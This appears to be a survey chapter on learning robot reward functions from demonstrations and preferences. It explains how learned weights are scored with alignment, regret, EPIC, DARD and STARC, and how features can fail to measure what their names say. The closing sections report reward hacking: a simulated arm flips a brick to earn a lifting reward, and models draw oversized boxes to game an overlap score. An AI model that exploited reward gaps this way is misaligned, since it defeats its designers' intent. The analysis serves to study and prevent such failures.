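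The 2020 paper by Bıyık and colleagues develops this method, called DemPref. Its starting belief is

b⁰(w) ∝ exp(β w·Σφ(ξ)) P(w),

where the sum runs over the demonstrations and P(w) is the prior. The formula omits the factor Z(w), which in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning compares a demonstration with its alternatives. For the coffee robot this would matter. A demonstration of B has 12 m of travel and 3 seconds near people, and since both numbers are positive, the formula favours weights that reward both. If the designer measures each feature from the average of the four routes, B is 1 m shorter and 0.125 seconds better than average, and the formula favours weights that penalise both. A designer who uses it should therefore centre the features first or restore Z(w).

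One demonstration greatly reduced the number of questions needed in simulation. With one demonstration and 10 questions, DemPref reached a weight alignment that took the learner without a demonstration 30 questions in the driving task, 35 in the lunar lander and 20 with the Fetch arm. Three demonstrations were not always better than one. With the Fetch arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three slowed learning by concentrating the belief on the wrong weights.

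Bıyık and colleagues give a proof that asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them before. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the learner can choose better questions after seeing it. The proof holds for a single question. For several questions, it assumes that a greedy sequence chosen after the demonstration is at least as informative as one chosen without it, and they acknowledge in the same paper that greedy information gain has no such guarantee.

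Fifteen people taught a real Fetch arm to reach a goal using both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 volume-removal questions, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations. The researchers chose these numbers so that a simulated learner did about equally well with each method. Participants thought the robot did the task better with DemPref and would rather use that system again. They did not find it easier, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

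### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A prior built from demonstrations also contains their errors. If the teacher never thought about the people in the corridor, the prior assigns high probability to values of b near zero, and the robot has to use its first questions to correct that. In 2026, Merker and colleagues proposed correcting the prior before asking any questions. They reuse their earlier test of which features vary suspiciously between demonstrations, and sort the features into three groups.

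1. For features that the teacher attended to, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
2. For features that the teacher neglected, it discards what it learned and starts from a flat belief.
3. For features that a language model judges irrelevant to the task, it concentrates the belief near zero, more tightly the more often the model gives that verdict in ten attempts.

Most of the uncertainty now lies in the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads to questions about them without any added rule. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on it. The learner then assumes that the answer depends on that feature alone.

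Merker and colleagues tested this with simulated people and a simulated arm that carried either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the four relevant features. They scored each method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories that its learned weights ranked highest, scaled to the range of available rewards. Averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the corrected prior beat ordinary active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove task, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed.

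A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than ordinary active learning but worse than the full method, so much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about neglected features. If the robot wrongly decides that the teacher neglected a feature, it discards a good estimate and does worse at first, because it needs several answers to replace that estimate.

When simulated people were told which feature to concentrate on and the teacher had neglected one feature, performance rose over the first few questions and then fell. Merker and colleagues attribute this to the cap on the length of the weight vector. For the coffee robot, suppose the person hears that only time near people matters, and picks B over A. The model gives that answer the probability 1/(1 + exp(−3βb)), which rises with b without limit and doesn't involve a. Each such answer pushes b up without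 showing how b compares with a. Because a² + b² can't exceed 1, raising b eventually forces a down. Once b reaches 0.9, a can be at most 0.44, the trade-off rate is above 2, and the robot takes C, even if the person values a metre and a second equally. These questions can establish that the person minds the robot being close, but not how many metres they would trade for a second of it.

The researchers also ran a study of the coffee task with 12 people, who each tried all four combinations of ordinary or corrected prior, with or without an explanation. In each combination, participants answered ten questions about a robot whose simulated teacher had neglected the laptop, and ten about one whose teacher had neglected the person. The corrected prior and the explanation each raised the reward significantly, by about the same amount, and using both raised it the most.

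| Condition | Workload (0 to 100) | Average rank (1 = liked best) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prior, no explanation | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Corrected prior, no explanation | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary prior, explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Corrected prior, explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Explanations reduced the workload and made the questions easier to answer and understand, although the differences in rank were not significant. Explanations still helped after ten questions, which they did not do in the simulations with one neglected feature. The simulated people who received no explanation attended to every feature equally, which real people watching two arm motions presumably don't, so real people had more to gain from being told which features to watch.

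The study measured how well people could convey an assigned goal rather than their own preferences. Merker and colleagues told participants the four objectives and showed them three good trajectories before each condition. They also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so errors in the sorting step could not affect the results. Participants watched the motions in simulation because executing arbitrary trajectories on a real arm near people would be unsafe. With a real arm, a safety filter would have removed the bad options, and a reward learned only from acceptable behaviour tends to overrate behaviour that people would reject.

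A separate group in the earlier study guided the arm by hand to correct the same kind of omission. They reported far more physical effort than the people who answered questions with explanations (31.7 against 3.8 out of 100), but the difference in overall workload was not significant. Some participants disliked having their attention directed to one feature. One preferred to balance the features on their own, and another was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest. The explained questions leave out this trade-off rate.

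## How close are learned weights to the true ones, and does closeness matter?

Much of the evidence that one method learns weights faster than another comes from experiments with simulated users. A real person can't write down their true weights, so researchers who want to check an estimate have to simulate a user whose weights they know. Wilde and Alonso-Mora, who reviewed how researchers in human–robot interaction evaluate learned rewards, give this as the reason simulated users are so common. The usual experiment has four steps.

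1. Draw a weight vector at random and treat it as the person's true preferences.
2. Let the learner ask its questions. A program answers them using the true weights, usually under the Boltzmann rule, so it sometimes makes mistakes.
3. Take the learner's estimate, often the mean of its posterior.
4. Score the estimate against the true vector, and repeat with other random vectors.

Bıyık and Sadigh compared their batch methods this way. The program usually answers by the rule the learner assumes, so the experiment measures how quickly a method learns when its model of people is right.

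### Five scores

Let w be the true vector and ŵ the learned one. Weight alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

alignment = ŵ·w / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w‖).

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A score needs a baseline because unrelated vectors can also score high. If all weights lie between 0 and 1, two random vectors with eight features have an average alignment of about 0.76.

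Squared weight error is the average of (ŵᵢ − wᵢ)² over the features. Multiplying one vector by a positive constant changes this error but not the alignment, so the error only makes sense after fixing the length of both vectors. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes another problem with distances of this kind. Multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number and by a tiny negative number gives two rewards that are very close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

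Relative reward measures the behaviour that the learned weights ŵ produce. The experimenter finds the best trajectory under ŵ, calculates its reward under the true weights w, and divides by the best reward possible under w. If rewards are negative, as they are for costs, the ratio is inverted so that 1 is still a perfect score. Regret is the difference between the same two rewards, or sometimes 1 minus the relative reward. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) defined both alignment and relative reward in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* and left open which the learner should maximise.

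The last score measures how well the learner predicts held-out answers, which it hasn't seen. The score is either the share the learner gets right or the average log-probability it gave the actual answers.

| Score | Needs the true weights? | Needs a planner? | Depends on the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alignment | Yes | No | No |
| Squared weight error | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
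| Regret | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction of held-out answers | No | No | Yes, through the questions |

With real users, experimenters can compute only the last score unless they assign people a goal, as Merker and colleagues did in their coffee study.

The coffee robot example shows how much the scores can conflict. In the table, a person answers all six questions about the four routes without mistakes, and the last column gives the number of those answers that the learned weights predict. Length is in centimetres in the third row.

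| True penalties | Learned penalties | Alignment | Best route, true and learned | Relative reward | Answers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.7) | (1, 1.9) | 0.89 | B and B | 1 | 3 of 6 |
| (1, 0.67) | (1, 0.66) | 0.99998 | B and A | 0.9993 | 5 of 6 |
| (0.01, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.99995 | B and C | 0.88 | 1 of 6 |

The weights in the first pair are far apart but in the same behaviour region. Those in the second pair are on either side of the boundary at 2/3, so the robot takes a different route, but the person loses only 0.01.

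The third pair is the dangerous one because the learned weight on distance is zero, yet the alignment is still almost perfect. This happens because a penalty per centimetre is a small number. In metres the same two vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 1), with an alignment of 0.71. Changing the unit to centimetres also raises the first pair's alignment from 0.89 to 0.99996. The alignment that papers report to two decimal places therefore depends on how the features are scaled.

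### Two estimates that swap places

In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's vehicle example, moving only the goal changed which of two weight estimates was better. The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) have relative rewards of 0.98 and 0.92 with the first goal, and 0.95 and 1 with the second. Scores that compare weights can't show this change, because both estimates have an alignment of 0.98 with the true weights and a squared error of 0.01, whatever the goal.

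The published table lists the last value as .1 instead of 1. This must be a misprint, since the same row has zero regret and exactly the reward of the true weights. The table also lists a squared error of .01 for the true weights compared with themselves, which should be 0.

The same swap happens in the coffee building. If the true penalties are (1, 1), the estimates (1, 0.66) and (1, 1.5) both have an alignment of 0.98. The first sends the robot along A, for a total penalty of 16, and the second sends it along B, the best route, for a total of 15. If B closes, A becomes the best route. The first estimate still sends the robot along A, but the second sends it along C, for a total of 17 instead of 16.

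Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two theorems about the size of the regret. The first is that it can be arbitrarily large for any alignment below 1. For example, the robot in the third row of the table above, with penalties (0, 1), would take a detour of any length to avoid one second near a person, so lengthening the detour increases the regret.

The theorem covers every conceivable environment, and a designer who knows something about the building can do better. Write φ* for the features of the truly best route and φ̂ for those of the route the robot takes. The robot prefers φ̂ under its own weights, so ŵ·φ̂ ≥ ŵ·φ*, and therefore

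regret = w·φ* − w·φ̂ ≤ (w − ŵ)·(φ* − φ̂) ≤ ‖w − ŵ‖ ‖φ* − φ̂‖.

The four routes differ by at most 6 m and 5 seconds, so the distance between any two routes' feature vectors is at most 7.8. With both weight vectors scaled to length 1, an alignment of 0.98 makes ‖w − ŵ‖ equal to 0.2. The regret is at most the product of these two numbers, about 1.6, compared with a cost of 10.6 for the best route.

If penalties and features are never negative, there is also a limit that holds in every building. If each learned penalty is between m and M times the true one, then the learned cost of any route is between m and M times its true cost, so the true cost of the robot's choice is at most M/m times that of the best route. For (1, 0.66) against (1, 1), the limit is 1.52, while the actual ratio is 16/15. Units cancel out of M/m. In the third row of the table, the learned length penalty is 0, so m is 0 and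 there is no limit, as there should be. The limit is often very loose, and one badly estimated small penalty is enough to make it useless.

The second theorem is about reward-based scores. Unless the learned weights match the true ones perfectly, there are test environments where their relative reward is arbitrarily close to 0, however high it was in training. In the building whose routes were all between 12 and 12.3 m long, the penalties (0, 1) choose the right route for a person with (1, 1), so their relative reward is 1. In a building with a choice between a route like B and a 1,000 m route that passes nobody, the same penalties choose the 1,000 m route, and their relative reward is 15/1,000 = 0.015.

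### How often it happens

Worst-case theorems don't describe typical cases, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also ran simulations on three planning problems. They used the vehicle from the example with closeness to people as a third feature, the driving simulator that many preference-learning papers use, and a robot arm serving drinks. For each problem they drew 100 random weight vectors, used some of them as users' true weights, and treated all 100 as possible estimates for each user. They repeated this 40 times, which gave 1,000 combinations of user and environment per problem.

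| Problem | Features | Alignment and relative reward, mean correlation (range) | Relative reward in training and in testing, mean correlation (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 3 | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.96) | 0.44 (−0.50 to 0.97) |
| Driving | 4 | 0.45 (−0.39 to 0.96) | 0.48 (−0.57 to 0.90) |
| Serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 (−0.06 to 0.87) | 0.80 (−0.21 to 1.00) |

These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the relationship between two quantities follows a straight line. A correlation of 0.45 means that alignment accounts for about a fifth of the variation in reward. The ranges matter as much as the means because, for some users in some environments, higher alignment went with lower reward.

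Rank correlations, which measure only whether the order is preserved, were similar except in the driving problem, where the rank correlation between training and test reward was 0.76. Estimates that did better in training therefore mostly did better in testing too, but the size of their advantage in training poorly predicted its size in testing.

In plots for individual users, reward sometimes rose steadily with alignment. In easy environments, almost any estimate with an alignment above 0.5 did nearly as well as the true weights. In others, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 had a relative reward below 0.25, though Wilde and Alonso-Mora rescaled the rewards in each plot, so this isn't a quarter of the best possible reward. In the remaining cases, alignment and reward had little or no relationship.

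These correlations may not hold for real learners, because the estimates in the simulations were random vectors spread over the whole range rather than learned weights. A learner that has asked thirty sensible questions produces estimates much closer to the truth, and the correlation within that narrower range could be higher or lower.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge other limits. They don't identify which kinds of feature make the problem worse, they didn't study how often it affects published results, and their planning problems are fairly simple.

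### What papers report now

Researchers have only partly moved away from comparing weights. The journal version of the batch work, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), still reports alignment, but acknowledges its drawbacks and adds the log-likelihood of held-out answers. It omits the reward of the resulting policy on the grounds that it is about learning a reward, not optimising one. Ellis and colleagues dropped distances between weights because such distances correlate poorly with differences in what the rewards do. They instead scored their learners by held-out log-likelihood, by how similarly two rewards rank trajectories, and by a distance called EPIC.

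*Improving through Interaction* (2026) reports both alignment and regret, measured with simulated users. Each is the area under its curve across all the questions, divided by the number of questions, so a method that gets close early scores better than one that gets equally close later. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) instead score a reward by how well its ranking of trajectories matches a person's.

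Merker and colleagues use normalised reward, the score from their preference study, which runs from the worst of 10,000 test trajectories to the best. With true penalties of (1, 1), a robot that takes A has a relative reward of 0.94, but its normalised reward is only 0.5 because the four routes' totals run from 15 to 17. Adding a 40 m route that passes nobody, which no sensible robot would take, raises A's normalised reward to 0.96. Percentage gains in normalised reward are therefore comparable only within one set of trajectories.

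The 10,000 trajectories also connect many starting points and goals, and the learned weights rank them all in one list. The score measures whether the weights identify very good motions, but it doesn't directly measure whether a robot using them would choose the best motion between a particular start and goal, as a working robot must.

Researchers still usually test reward learning with simulated users. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review by Muslimani and Taylor of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than the authors. Unlike the simulated raters, the eight participants in the 2026 paper's own study often gave different ratings to trajectories that earned similar rewards from the environment. Even so, the paper's method performed only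 slightly differently with human ratings than with simulated ones.

### More environments

The obvious response to the swap is to compute relative reward in several environments, as is common elsewhere in machine learning. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest this, and also suggest choosing test environments that are as unfavourable as possible. Unlike random tests, that could put a limit on the error in any environment.

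For linear rewards with two features, two weight vectors lead to different routes only if the building has a boundary between their trade-off rates. Suppose the true rate is 1 m per second and the learned rate is 1.1. The coffee building has no boundary between them, and closing any one of its four routes doesn't create one. All five versions give a relative reward of 1, and testing in more buildings without a boundary between these rates would add no information.

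Wilde and Alonso-Mora also propose adjusting the estimate after learning. Among all the weights that do equally well in training, the designer would choose those that do best in the worst test case. In the coffee building, every rate between 2/3 and 2 does equally well, because the robot takes B at all of them. If B closed and the person's rate could be anywhere in that range, taking A would lose up to 4 points, C up to 2.7 and D up to 1.7. The designer should therefore pick a rate at which the robot would take D, such as 1.25. This is a sensible precaution, but a colleague who later reads "1.25 m per second" in the configuration file will think it describes the person.

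### EPIC distance

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that compares rewards without planning. Training a policy on a learned reward is an unreliable test of that reward. The policy may do badly because the training failed, or do well even though the reward is wrong in ways that only another environment would reveal.

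The first step removes potential shaping, the kind of change that made the person seem to like the west door. For each move from state s to s′ by action a, it computes

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently at random. A potential that adds reward for arriving at s′ takes the same amount off every move that leaves s′, and the two cancel.

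The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards over a chosen collection of moves, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The first step is linear in R, so for a reward w·φ the designer can clean each feature once and apply the weights afterwards. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the cleaned features over the coverage distribution, then

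ρ = ŵᵀΣw / √(ŵᵀΣŵ · wᵀΣw).

This is weight alignment with Σ inserted, and it corrects two faults of the original. A change of units changes Σ and the weights in opposite directions, so ρ stays the same. It also handles features that always vary together. In the first building, the three ways of splitting a penalty between nearness and noise are at distance 0 from one another, because each route gets the same reward under all three.

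For the coffee robot, we can treat each route as one move from the kitchen to the desk. The cleaning step then adds the same amount to every route, so ρ is the correlation between the routes' rewards under the two sets of weights. If the four routes are equally likely, the EPIC distances for the three pairs in the earlier table are 0.85, 0.005 and 0.85. EPIC separates the third pair, which is nearly identical by alignment. It also puts the first pair far apart, although both sets of weights lead the robot to choose B.

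That second result is consistent with what Gleave and colleagues claim. They prove that a small distance limits the regret, and say plainly that a large one doesn't imply any. The first pair do part company if B closes. The limit is

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and K is large if the coverage distribution rarely includes moves that the best policies make. For the second pair, with γ = 0 and K = 4, the limit works out at about 4.5 points. The actual regret is 0.01, so the formula is more useful as a guarantee that regret vanishes as D shrinks than as an estimate.

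The limit applies even to environments with different dynamics. Gleave and colleagues tested this by learning rewards for a point that had to steer round a wall, then training policies both in that maze and in one with the wall moved. Two rewards within 0.07 of the true reward, measured on random movements, produced near-expert policies in both mazes. Two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced poor policies in both.

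Gleave and colleagues also built a reward to break EPIC. It was correct everywhere except at one distant spot, which it rewarded more than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on random movements and practically zero on an expert's movements, because neither visited the spot. A policy trained on this reward did badly. When they mixed random and expert movements, the distance rose to 0.4. A designer using EPIC for a linear reward also has to choose the coverage distribution carefully, because a feature that barely varies in it barely affects the distance.

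### A distance that knows what the robot can do

The random draws in EPIC's first step include moves that no robot could make. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, a move for which a learned reward is likely to be arbitrarily wrong. They propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which instead draws the next states from a model of how the environment works.

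In a simulated task of dodging bouncing balls, a policy trained on a neural network fitted to a shaped version of the true reward did at least as well as one trained on the true reward itself. The network's distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD. In a task where an arm reaches for a target, the policy trained on a reward learned from preferences scored 33 points, while the policy trained on the fitted reward scored 82. The preference-based reward was nevertheless slightly closer to the true one under EPIC (0.165 against 0.182). Under DARD the fitted reward was closer (0.050 against 0.064), which matches the order of the policies' scores.

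A linear reward with a few weights is less likely than a neural network to give extreme values for impossible moves, but its features can still be extreme. Speed computed from two successive positions, for example, is enormous for a robot that teleports. On the other hand, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring moves all earn nearly the same reward, as happens with short time steps and a smooth reward such as the negative distance to a goal. Many hand-named robot features, such as distance to a laptop, are smooth in this way. DARD also assumes that the environment will work much the same way when the robot is in use.

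Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal policies and that DARD has none. They also prove that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret, under the definition of regret they favour. One cause is that EPIC treats some equivalent rewards as different. Suppose a lift comes at once half the time. A reward of 2 for a prompt lift and 0 for a late one is equivalent to a reward of 1 either way, because the robot can't influence when the lift comes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that the EPIC distance between rewards that differ only in this way can be arbitrarily close to 1.

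Skalse and colleagues propose distances, called STARC, that remove such differences and give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. In their experiments, these distances tracked worst-case regret more closely than EPIC or DARD did. Computing them requires the transition probabilities, so a designer has to repeat the calculation for each building. EPIC does not require these probabilities, but *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that it is unreliable when the sample contains few of the possible moves.

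All of these distances compare a learned reward with a true one, which Gleave and colleagues concede is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing learned rewards with each other, arguing that a large cluster of similar rewards from different methods is more likely to be right. That helps against errors peculiar to one method, but not against errors the methods share. For example, if the person avoids route D because of the library, every method whose only features are length and time near people will be wrong, and several may learn similar rewards.

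### A driving test for weights

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, replaced the distance with a yes-or-no question, which they liken to a driving test. Is everything that the robot might consider best also best for the person? For a robot that maximises a linear reward in the same features as the person, they give an exact test. It uses the same differences in feature expectations as Brown and Niekum's inequalities for a behaviour region, here between the person's best actions and the rest. These differences form the rows of a matrix Δ, and the robot passes if

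Δŵ > 0

in every row. The inequality is strict, which excludes the all-zero weights and the ties on the region's boundaries.

If the person's penalties are (1, 1), the test for the coffee robot is 3b > 2a and 4a > 2b. The robots with (1, 0.7) and (1, 1.9) pass, and those with (1, 0.66) and (0, 1) fail, which matches what each robot will do in this building. The designer can get the same result without seeing the weights by asking the robot to choose between A and B and between B and C. The same two questions work for any robot.

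A designer who expects B to close can require the robot to pass the test both with and without B. With B closed, the person would want A, which is the best remaining option only if b/a is below 8/7. The two questions become "A or B" and "A or D", and the robot with (1, 1.9) now fails. Brown and colleagues describe extending the test to a known set of environments but leave it for future work.

They also prove that two tests are enough to establish whether a robot is within ε of the best policy in every environment with the same states and the same reward, whatever its actions and dynamics. By comparison, the number of tests active learning needs grows with the number of states and the precision required. However, the tester must know the reward, be able to build any environment, and see the robot's entire policy in each test environment.

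A test can be exact only if the robot is perfectly rational. If the tester can only watch which actions the robot takes, no test is conclusive, because the robot might act differently the next time. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the states to watch in small grid worlds. The most accurate one followed trajectories chosen by Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm and was nearly perfect.

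The harder problem is that the person's weights are unknown. Brown and colleagues first ask the person preference questions, then keep the informative ones as the test. To allow for small errors, they can drop questions where the estimated difference in reward is below ε. In the driving simulator, with a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly. One of these tests had only six questions, drawn from 100 answers. Collecting more than 50 answers brought little improvement. In a pilot, a test built from real people's answers was 72% accurate.

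The drop from 100% to 72% is a reason for caution about every simulated result in this field, though one pilot can't show what caused it. Mistaken answers are one possible cause. As with Shi and Knox's hard cuts, a single mistaken "C over A" would exclude the person's true rate, and a robot with exactly the right weights would then fail the test.

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the robot and the person use the same features. They argue that robots can increasingly detect when their features don't explain what a person does and ask about the missing one, and that an approximate match may be good enough. People in the pilot judged what they saw on a screen, not a list of feature values, and Brown and colleagues take the result as a hint that the approach can work despite this difference.

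## Does a feature measure what its name says?

A robot and a person may share only the names of features, though Brown and colleagues' test assumes they share the features themselves. The robot computes a number from the designer's formula, while the person thinks of whatever the name brings to mind. Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that a driver's true reward is easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but hard to write as a function of states. Narrower terms such as "collision" are also hard to write this way.

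There are five common reasons a feature may not measure what its name says. The designer may measure a stand-in for the thing named, combine the moments of a trajectory in a way that hides the important one, use a threshold or curve that flattens the measurement, rely on an estimate of where things are, or make a mistake in the code.

### A stand-in for the thing named

In the simulated scenes of Merker and colleagues, the feature "human" is the horizontal distance from the robot's gripper to the person, added up over the 21 points of a trajectory. It ignores height, so a cup that passes a metre above someone's head counts as very close. It also ignores the robot's elbow and the carried object, so the elbow could touch someone's shoulder without changing the value. Merker and colleagues store the positions of all the joints at every point, so they could have used the joint nearest the person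 instead.

The feature "coffee" is meant to measure how upright the cup is, but it uses the tilt of the gripper. It equals 1 when the gripper is upright and −1 when it is upside down, so it would stay at 1 if the cup slipped in an upright gripper. It also leaves out sudden acceleration, which can spill coffee from an upright cup. The feature "point" measures how directly a utensil points at the person, and its value is the same at 10 cm as across the room. A designer who wants to penalise pointing only when the utensil is close to the person would need a feature that combines pointing and distance, because a weighted sum of the two can't do that.

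### One touch in 21 points

Suppose one path touches an obstacle at a single point and is 0.5 m away at the other 20, and another path is 0.4 m away at every point. The first path's average distance is 20 × 0.5 / 21 = 0.476 m, so a robot that maximises average distance will choose it and hit the obstacle. An arm can't jump from 0.5 m to 0 between neighbouring points, but if the distance is 0.25 m just before and after the touch, the average is still 0.452 m.

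The table compares several ways to turn the 21 distances into one feature. In the last two rows, lower is better.

| Feature | Touches once | Always 0.4 m | Path it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10.0 m | 8.4 m | Touches once |
| Average | 0.476 m | 0.4 m | Touches once |
| Final distance | 0.5 m | 0.4 m | Touches once |
| Minimum | 0 m | 0.4 m | Always 0.4 m |
| Points within 0.2 m | 1 | 0 | Always 0.4 m |
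| Average of exp(−d) | 0.625 | 0.670 | Touches once |

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) uses the formula in the last row for a robot arm's closeness to an obstacle. The exponential gives extra importance to small distances, but if d is in metres, it would have to be exp(−5.7d) or steeper to change the result here.

The minimum distance is the same for a path that touches the obstacle once and a path that rests against it throughout. A sum can reward the robot for lingering near the obstacle when trajectories differ in length, because 30 points at 0.3 m add up to 9 m, while 21 points at 0.4 m add up to only 8.4 m. Merker and colleagues avoid this by giving every trajectory 21 points, but their totals can still obscure brief events. A path that holds the cup upside down at one point and upright at the other 20 has a "coffee" total of 19, about the same as a path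 that tilts the cup by 25° throughout.

### Bins and exponentials

Abbeel and Ng's "collision" is one of ten distance features. It is on when the distance to the nearest car in the lane, rounded to a whole number of car lengths, is zero. Their simulator takes ten samples a second, so the nasty driver's collision rate of 0.1167 means 140 samples out of 1,200, or 14 seconds of contact in two minutes. The rate doesn't show how many crashes there were. The feature also leaves out cars in the neighbouring lane, which a driver might hit while changing lanes.

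The rounding blurs the line between a crash and a near miss. If distance is measured from bumper to bumper, a gap of 0.4 car lengths counts as a collision. If it is measured from centre to centre, two cars 0.9 lengths apart overlap, but their distance rounds to 1. The farthest bin is seven lengths away, or about 35 m for a car 5 m long, which a car travelling at 25 m/s covers in 1.4 seconds. So at that speed, no weights on these features can express a preference for a two-second gap, although "safe following distance" comes first in Abbeel and Ng's list of what drivers care about.

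The driving simulator in many preference-learning papers uses smooth curves instead of bins. Bıyık gives formulas for its four features, each averaged over the trip:

| Feature | Formula | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre | 1 |
| Speed | (v − 1)², where v is the car's speed | 0 |
| Heading | cos θ, where θ is the angle between the car and the road | 1 |
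| Other car | exp(−7x² − 3y²), where x and y are the distances to the other car across and along the road | 0 |

An extended version of the simulator counts a car as having finished in a lane if it is within 0.08 of the lane's centre. At that distance the lane feature is still 0.83, so a car that stays 0.08 off centre for the whole trip gets 83% of the best lane score. Changing lanes lowers the score only slightly, because the formula always uses the nearest lane. The feature is 0.0006 at a distance of 0.5 and practically zero beyond that, so a car far from the road gains almost nothing by moving back towards it.

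The speed feature is 0.25 both at half the target speed and at one and a half times the target. A parked car scores the same as one going twice the target speed. The target is always 1, regardless of traffic.

The heading feature is a cosine averaged over the trip. The cosine barely changes near 0°, so a 10° drift lowers it by only 0.015. Because of the averaging, a 30° swerve that lasts a tenth of the trip scores the same as a steady drift of about 9°.

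The **other car** feature scores 1 when two cars are in exactly the same place. It scores 0.84 when they drive side by side, if neighbouring lane centres are about 0.16 apart, as the 0.08 threshold suggests. A car that drives alongside another for the whole trip therefore scores much worse than one that spends a tenth of the trip inside the other car and the rest far away, which scores about 0.1. The formula doesn't use the cars' sizes, their closing speed or whether they touched.

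The names can also suggest the wrong sign. Bıyık and Sadigh describe the second and fourth features as "having high speed" and "avoiding collisions". If they used these formulas, as seems likely, the speed feature is lowest at the target speed and the fourth is highest during a collision. The 2024 version, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, calls the fourth feature the distance to the other vehicle, but its value falls as that distance grows. A designer who relied on that name would read a positive weight as a preference for keeping away from the other vehicle, when it would mean a preference for getting close.

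The formula also doesn't test for contact, so its weight can't show whether the participant who saw some collisions as near misses was right.

### Estimates and coding errors

Merker and colleagues also taught a real arm to carry a knife through a kitchen without endangering a cat. They built a model of the kitchen in PyBullet, a physics simulator, and learned the reward offline. The "cat" feature is the horizontal distance to the cat, so it is only as accurate as the cat position the robot uses. A robot in a home would have to estimate that position with a camera, and if the estimate were a second old, the feature would measure the distance to where the cat was a second earlier. Merker and colleagues leave moving objects to future work.

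Coding errors are harder to document, because papers rarely print their code, but Bıyık's table for the extended driving simulator shows what such an error could look like. The formula for the feature labeled "min distance to other car" appears to take the minimum of an expression like the fourth formula above, with a bracket out of place. With the bracket corrected, the expression is smallest when the other car is farthest away, so its minimum would describe the safest moment of the trip, and a crash would usually leave it unchanged. The designer needs the maximum. Another row, labeled "mean jerk", seems to give the maximum acceleration. These may be slips in the table rather than in the program, but Bıyık does acknowledge that reward models with expert-designed features are prone to errors in the feature functions.

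### The flipped brick

An optimiser can turn a small gap between what a feature measures and what its name says into strange behaviour. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack one brick on another. Part of their reward treats the first brick as grasped once its height above the table passes a threshold, which they say is possible only if the arm has lifted it.

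Whether a brick's height shows that it has been lifted depends on which part of the brick is measured. In a widely retold episode from this work, one version of the reward used the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised that face by the height of a whole brick but left the brick on the table.

Measuring from the centre of the brick would remove the reward for flipping it, but the robot could still earn the reward without lifting the brick. If a brick is 4 cm long and 2 cm high, its centre is 1 cm above the table when it lies flat and 2 cm above when it stands on end. With a threshold of 1.5 cm, a brick standing on end would count as lifted.

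The same thing happens outside robotics. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained to locate objects in images can raise their score by drawing oversized boxes. The score is the area where the drawn box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in either of two neighbouring places, and a model is rewarded whenever it scores at least 0.5. A model that draws a box around one place is rewarded half the time, while a model that draws a box around both always scores 0.5 and is rewarded every time.

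Language models that write reward code or propose features can make the same mistakes. The code may contain a variable called `lifted` with a sensible comment but a faulty formula, and a designer who checks only the names would approve it. Because its name is relevant, the feature would presumably also pass Merker and colleagues' filter for irrelevant features.

### Deriving features from outcomes

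Shi and Knox propose a procedure for choosing features more carefully. Knox had led the audit that found that crash penalties in published driving rewards were far too small.

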